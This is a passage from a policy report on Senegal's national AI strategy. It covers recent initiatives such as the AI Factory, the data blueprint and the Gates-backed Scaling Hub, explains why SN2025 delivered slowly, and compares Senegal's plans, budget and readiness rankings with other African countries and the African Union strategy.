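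The government presented the Senegal AI Factory, the flagship of the Digital Factory, in Tokyo in the summer of 2026. It is described as a platform to support start-ups, researchers, companies and public offices. allAfrica's *Le pays mise sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists what the country would need for it to succeed, including enough computing capacity, reliable electricity and trained engineers. The article gives no funding amount or opening date and does not mention the 2023 strategy. It is unclear whether the AI Factory and the national AI centre are the same project.

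The ministry has also been preparing a national data blueprint, a plan to draw economic and social value from data. Work began in June 2026 with support from Smart Africa and GIZ. Senegal is one of three pilot countries, along with Kenya and Lesotho. At a workshop on 21 and 22 September, ministries, universities, companies and civil society groups reviewed the draft, which the ministry was then to finish. Koussa (2026), in *Données et IA*, reports that the blueprint is meant to encourage services based on data and AI and is tied to Senegal 2050. Koussa gives no budget and does not mention the AI strategy.

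The blueprint fits awkwardly with the National Data Strategy, which the ministry began in 2023 with the same two partners and which runs until 2028. The blueprint may turn that strategy into concrete projects, or it may be a second plan for much the same purpose, written before the ministry has carried out the first.

On 29 October 2026, the government and the Gates Foundation launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub in Dakar. The hub aims to bring AI systems that work in trials into wide use, with health and farming among the first sectors. Many AI projects stop after the trial. An application that gives good advice to 200 farmers still needs phone support, staff, local-language versions and funding before it can serve 200,000.

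Ba (2026), in *Sénégal et Fondation Gates lancent à Dakar un hub pour déployer l'IA*, reports that the partnership also includes digital public infrastructure, above all a secure digital identity for every citizen, and a delivery unit to oversee and follow up the state's digital projects. Ba gives no amount for the hub or either of these parts. The article places the hub under the Digital Factory and the New Deal and does not mention the 2023 strategy.

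In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced plans to spend at least 1 billion dollars worldwide on access to AI over two years, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Senegal's share is not public. The Scaling Hub is more credible than the AI Factory because it has a wealthy partner in the foundation. Gabi Adotevi, a programme officer who presented the agreement, expected people to notice the effects gradually over the coming years.

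### Why delivery has been slow

Senegal had trouble carrying out digital plans before the AI strategy. SN2025, the national digital strategy for 2016 to 2025, was estimated to cost 1,361 billion francs, or about 2.1 billion euros. According to the slides and the brochure, the state carried out 19% of the strategy overall, with 12% of its 69 projects and 36% of its 28 reforms completed. The reforms may have done better because the state can complete a reform by passing a law or decree.

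The new government published these rates for its predecessor's work in 2025, while presenting its own replacement, so it had a reason to choose a strict measure. The rates also have no clear date. The slides give them alongside a 2020 update of SN2025, and if they describe the situation then, the final result may have been better.

The previous management of Sénégal Numérique SA, the state's digital company, had announced that 34 of 970 administrative procedures were online. The ministry checked and found that citizens could complete none of the 34 entirely online. It left out the procedures of the tax and customs authorities and of the national school of administration, which it treated separately. Reported progress can therefore depend on whether officials count a downloadable form as a digital procedure. The AI strategy has the same weakness, especially in its training target.

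The ministry blames weak coordination for most of SN2025's problems. According to the Government of Senegal's brochure, the strategy had no single framework for steering, monitoring and evaluation, and public bodies bought separate systems that could not exchange data. According to the slides, the state spent more than 100 billion francs on data centres that were then largely underused, while ministries kept buying their own servers. The justice ministry's small servers alone cost 150 million francs, more than the average budget planned for an action in the AI strategy. The ministry expected such duplication to cost over 10 billion francs across the state, 1.5 times the AI strategy's two-year budget.

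Isidore Diouf, the head of Sénégal Numérique SA, told Socialnetlink in 2025 that venture capital, which young technology companies usually rely on, was almost non-existent in Senegal. He compared this with the 109 billion euros of AI investment that France had just announced. He wanted the state to invest first, and banks and wealthy entrepreneurs to follow.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different parts of the strategy. Start-ups need capital, which better committees won't provide. Poor coordination is the better explanation for the data lake, the cluster and the use of AI in public services, which all require several institutions to work together. SN2025 is not evidence that money was plentiful. The 1,361 billion francs was a cost estimate, and although the brochure refers to "colossal" investment, neither document shows how much the state actually spent.

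Senegal's public debt may also have limited spending, but the ministry does not list it as a cause of SN2025's poor record. The change of government is easier to connect to the AI strategy, because it came during the first wave of actions, and the officials who were supposed to start them then spent months preparing a different plan.

In the slides, the government proposes to address the coordination problem by centralising decisions in one body, led jointly by the presidency, the digital ministry, the finance ministry and others. This body would rank the state's digital projects and approve them before they receive money. The delivery unit in the Gates partnership would help with follow-up. This could prevent some duplicated spending, but it could also slow small AI trials if each one has to wait for several ministries to approve it.

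The government is looking abroad for funding. At a United Nations meeting on AI in Switzerland in July 2026, the digital minister, Samba Diouf, asked governments, companies and philanthropic organisations to contribute more resources and expertise to an international network of AI training centres. He also welcomed proposals for a global AI fund and a platform to coordinate donors, according to allAfrica's *IA* (2026). Such a fund could help Senegal, but it was still only a proposal, and the AI strategy had little more than two years left.

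## How the strategy compares with others in Africa

Senegal was one of the earlier African countries to produce a national AI strategy, but not the first. According to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study with information up to April 2026, Mauritius adopted one in 2018, Egypt in 2020, and Rwanda and Tunisia in 2022. The case study lists Senegal under 2023 with Ghana, Benin and Zimbabwe, although it also lists Zimbabwe under 2026. It gives 2023 as Senegal's year of adoption but cites no decree, so it doesn't establish whether the government formally adopted the text.

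Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania and Zambia followed in 2024, and Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya and Nigeria in 2025. That makes 17 countries, or 16 without Lesotho, which the OECD also lists as still drafting its strategy. Burkina Faso, which is missing from the April list, approved an AI roadmap in 2026 (Capmad, *Burkina Faso approves its AI roadmap*). Gabon was still finalising its strategy on 30 November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). South Africa has only a policy framework, and it is not on the World Bank's list of economies with a strategy (McLeod, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report*). The best count for the end of 2026 is therefore 17 or 18, about a third of the continent's countries.

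Other counts are lower. The Point's undated *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* cites a Carnegie Endowment tracker with twelve strategies and three policies. The tracker defines a strategy as a road map and a policy as a set of more specific guidelines, so definitions explain part of the gap. AlgeriaTech, a news site, counts only six adopters, but it leaves out Rwanda, which has had a strategy since 2022.

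### Six strategies compared

The OECD describes Côte d'Ivoire's plan in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) and Mauritania's in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Mauritania 2024–2029* (2026). For Kenya, Digital Watch's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy* covers the drafting, AlgeriaTech gives a budget, and Williams (2026) reports the targets in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*. Whitehead (2026) covers Rwanda's newest institution in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*. A dash means that these works give no information on that point.

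| Country | Date and period | Outside partners | Published budget | Measurable targets | Governing body | Evidence of execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 2023, to 2028 | Expertise France, GIZ | FCFA 6.7 billion for 2024–2025 | About 90,000 people trained by 2028; a cluster by end of 2025 | Digital ministry; governance body and ethics committee planned | Sen Hub IA courses; research on the Taouey supercomputer |
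| Rwanda | 2022 | Gates Foundation, for a later AI hub | – | – | National AI agency, approved June 2026 | National ethics guidelines; agreement on the hub |
| Benin | 2023 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2024 or 2025, to 2030 | World Bank | – | Indicators planned, no figures given | National AI agency and council planned | – |
| Mauritania | 2024 to 2029 | – | – | 12 objectives, 30 measures | Digital ministry | – |
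| Kenya | 2025 to 2030 | GIZ, German development ministry, European Union | About $1.14 billion over five years | Over 100,000 km of optic fibre by 2027 | – | Implementation roadmap; national AI curriculum |

Kenya's budget is much larger. It works out at about 228 million dollars a year, while Senegal planned roughly 5.1 million euros a year for 2024 and 2025. Kenya has about three times as many people but would spend roughly forty times as much. The two budgets probably cover different things, because Kenya's documents include fibre, mobile networks, data centres and cloud capacity. Williams reports that the fibre programme had already connected all 47 counties in its first two phases, so some of the money may be for work that Kenya would have done anyway.

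Ethiopia is a closer match for Senegal. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ethiopia set aside 1.13 billion birr, or about 7.7 million dollars, for AI. Senegal's budget looks fairly ordinary next to that.

Rwanda has gone further than Senegal in putting an agency in charge of AI. The agency is probably not Africa's first dedicated AI institution, despite the headline on Whitehead's article, because Iida and colleagues describe an Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute that already works on farming, health care and justice. Côte d'Ivoire also wants a national agency to carry out its strategy, supported by a council that includes outside groups. Senegal's equivalent is still only an idea. This difference probably matters, because an agency that works only on AI has a reason to keep a strategy going when the government changes, whereas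 Senegal's digital ministry had a New Deal to write.

Côte d'Ivoire has the most detailed arrangements for checking progress, with indicators, regular reports, a digital dashboard, external evaluations and a review every five years. Mauritania also lists a monitoring mechanism. Senegal does better on targets. Mauritania's figure of 30 is the number of measures in its document, and the government could complete all of them without anyone knowing how many people had learned to use AI. Senegal's training target is loose, but it at least gives a number of people to train.

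The Ivorian plan also calls for stricter regulation, with a dedicated AI law, audits of algorithms, a right for citizens to contest automated decisions and a "SafeAI" label for certified products. Senegal's strategy asks for flexible rules. This approach has some support from the OECD's case study, according to which African governments can often do more by adapting and enforcing existing data protection, consumer and sector laws than by drafting a new AI law. However, Senegal has not finished adapting its laws. Its regulatory sandbox, which the government treats as part of its start-up policy, was not yet operating in spring 2026.

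### The African Union's strategy

The African Union adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at a meeting in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy has fifteen action areas, and member states are to carry it out between 2025 and 2030, according to the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

Senegal's strategy already included much of what is in the African Union's continental strategy. Both link AI to a long-term development plan, which for the African Union is Agenda 2063. Both propose more training, support for start-ups, better access to data, regulatory sandboxes and impact assessments. They also share the idea of Ubuntu, which the African Union cites as a value that AI ethics should respect. Because of this overlap, Senegal probably would not have to rewrite its strategy to fit the continental one.

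The African Union goes further on what happens after a system is in use. Neither the OECD nor Fofana and colleagues mention the following among Senegal's plans:

- independent institutions that oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and offer redress to people whose rights someone has violated
- public registers of the AI systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain
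- standards for the AI systems that public bodies buy

Senegal's planned governance body could turn out to be such an institution.

These additions would affect the Dakar start-up that reads brain scans. Purchasing standards could require the company to show the system's error rate before a public hospital bought it. Patients could learn from a register that the hospital uses the system and where to complain about it. The African Union also lists the approval of AI as a medical device among the gaps that governments may need to fill, and Senegal's data law leaves that question open.

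The continental strategy is only a policy text, and several of these actions are worded as support that the African Union should give its members. Member states are still under some pressure to follow it. AlgeriaTech describes a first phase, in 2025 and 2026, in which every member state is to have a national strategy, governance structures and a way of raising money, with a formal review in 2027. Senegal would easily meet the strategy requirement, but it has few governance structures beyond the ministry and the data protection authority. It would only partly meet the funding requirement, because the African Union urges states to mobilise domestic resources and Senegal has relied heavily on foreign partners.

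### The claim to be West Africa's AI hub

Senegal's diplomatic record is the best argument for its regional ambition. In its August 2026 paper for the ITU, the government describes Senegal as the first African member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body in which governments and experts work together on AI policy. On 6 July 2026, Senegal co-chaired a session on AI divides at a global dialogue on AI in Geneva (Ndongo, in *Dialogue mondial sur l'IA*). Its digital minister promoted a network of AI training centres there, and Senegal had earlier hosted one of the consultations on the network, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026).

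The same article shows the limits of this. Kenya and Saudi Arabia launched the network in 2025, and it has centres in Guinea and Niger as well as in Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda. Senegal is clearly good at getting a place in international discussions, and its officials also helped write the AI guidelines of six French-speaking countries. But a seat in Geneva doesn't provide the companies, researchers and computing power that a hub needs and that neighbouring countries would use.

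A laboratory at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar has developed SENEGAL-AI, a system for running large language models (the technology behind chatbots) under national control. It relies on the Taouey supercomputer and lets several organisations share one service. The government offers it as an example for other developing countries. Nigeria's comparable project, Atlas, is a language model that covers the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English.

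The readiness index allows a broader comparison. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, uses it to estimate how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. The latest edition covers 195 countries and has 69 indicators in six groups, or pillars:

- **Policy capacity:** a clear national plan, with resources and international cooperation behind it
- **Governance:** principles and rules that protect people
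- **Infrastructure:** computing power, networks and usable data
- **Public sector adoption:** digital public services and the use of AI in them
- **Development and diffusion:** the strength of the AI sector and the supply of skilled people
- **Resilience:** how well the country handles the social, economic and security effects of AI

Earlier editions of the ranking measured only how ready a government was to use AI in public services, so a country's rise or fall in rank since then means little. Oxford Insights withdrew the first version of the 2025 ranking because of errors. The figures here are from the corrected version of January 2026.

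| Country | World rank | Policy capacity | Governance | Infrastructure | Public sector adoption | Development and diffusion | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 39.1 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 42.7 |
| Ghana | 78 | 53.5 | 66.3 | 46.1 | 53.4 | 33.7 | 41.8 |
| Benin | 90 | 61.0 | 61.3 | 27.0 | 63.1 | 26.9 | 34.9 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 95 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 41.2 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 57.5 |
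| Senegal | 96 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.5 |

Senegal ranks fifth in West Africa, which makes it hard to describe as a regional leader. Kenya (68th) and Rwanda (74th) are also well ahead of it, while Mauritania is 138th. The most awkward comparison is with Benin, which has the same score for policy capacity but scores more than twice as high for public sector adoption.

Senegal does better on development and diffusion, the pillar closest to what a hub needs. It ranks third in West Africa, behind Nigeria and Ghana, and scores highest among the region's French-speaking countries. The gaps are small, though, and the index rates conditions within each country, so it can't show whether a company in Bamako would look to Dakar for help with AI.

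Côte d'Ivoire's strategy rivals Senegal's, aiming to make the country a regional leader in AI by 2030, partly in response to its low place in readiness rankings. It proposes data centres, a supercomputer (which Senegal already has), shared computing clusters, an innovation hub, money for start-ups and tax incentives for research. Côte d'Ivoire ranks one place above Senegal because it scores higher on infrastructure and especially on resilience, where it leads by 21 points. Senegal is ahead on the other four of the six pillars.

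On this evidence, Senegal has a slightly stronger AI sector than Côte d'Ivoire, but Nigeria leads West Africa. Nigeria also ranked first in Africa, and 38th of 135 countries, in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which rates frameworks, institutions and safeguards (allAfrica (2026)). Senegal could more plausibly aim to be the hub for French-speaking West Africa than for the whole region, because a shared language and similar legal systems give it an advantage over Nigeria there.

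### Whose priorities?

European agencies helped write the strategy, so it may reflect their priorities more than Senegal's. An agency that pays for workshops and consultants can influence which problems people discuss, and a ministry short of money has a reason to plan projects that donors like to fund.

Neither the OECD's entry nor Expertise France's project note for the Paris Peace Forum is strong evidence for the usual reply that Senegal consulted widely. The OECD's entry lists consultations with experts, stakeholders and the public, but Côte d'Ivoire's entry lists the same three kinds in the same words, which look like standard options on a form. Expertise France stresses its work with government, business and civil society, but it is describing its own project. A list of what the ministry changed after the consultations would be far more convincing, and neither source has one.

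Donors were at least as visible in Kenya as in Senegal. GIZ and the Kenyan government started the drafting in Nairobi on 8 April 2024, with German and European Union support and under the name of a German programme, FAIR Forward. About 70 people from companies, universities, government and civil society discussed the economy, regulation, talent and computing resources. The finished strategy still gives a large place to Kenya's own fibre programme, so foreign help with the drafting evidently left room for national priorities.

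Mauritania also chose nearly the same themes as Senegal (skills, research, regional cooperation, data and ethics), though the OECD's entry names no foreign partner in the drafting. The similarity between African strategies is therefore weak evidence that donors wrote them, although governments may all be borrowing from the same international models. The African Union had technical support from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and its strategy lists European, British and Canadian rules as examples to consider. Mauritania's chosen sectors differ from Senegal's and include fishing, energy and defence. Civilian aid agencies seldom pay for defence projects, so the absence of defence from the summaries of Senegal's strategy might be a weak sign of donor influence.

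Some of Senegal's content also has a clear local origin, such as the digital ministry's interest in translation and the link to the PSE.

Donors have more influence after publication, when they choose which activities to fund. The Gates Foundation, for example, agreed to set up an AI Scaling Hub with Rwanda in 2025 and launched another with Nigeria before it brought the idea to Dakar in October 2026. Senegal may well benefit from the hub, but the basic design came from the foundation. The OECD's case study lists falling development aid among the problems that African AI plans face, so a project with a single foreign funder could end for reasons unrelated to Senegal. France's support through Sen Hub IA is due to end in 2026 or 2027, at least a year before the strategy does.
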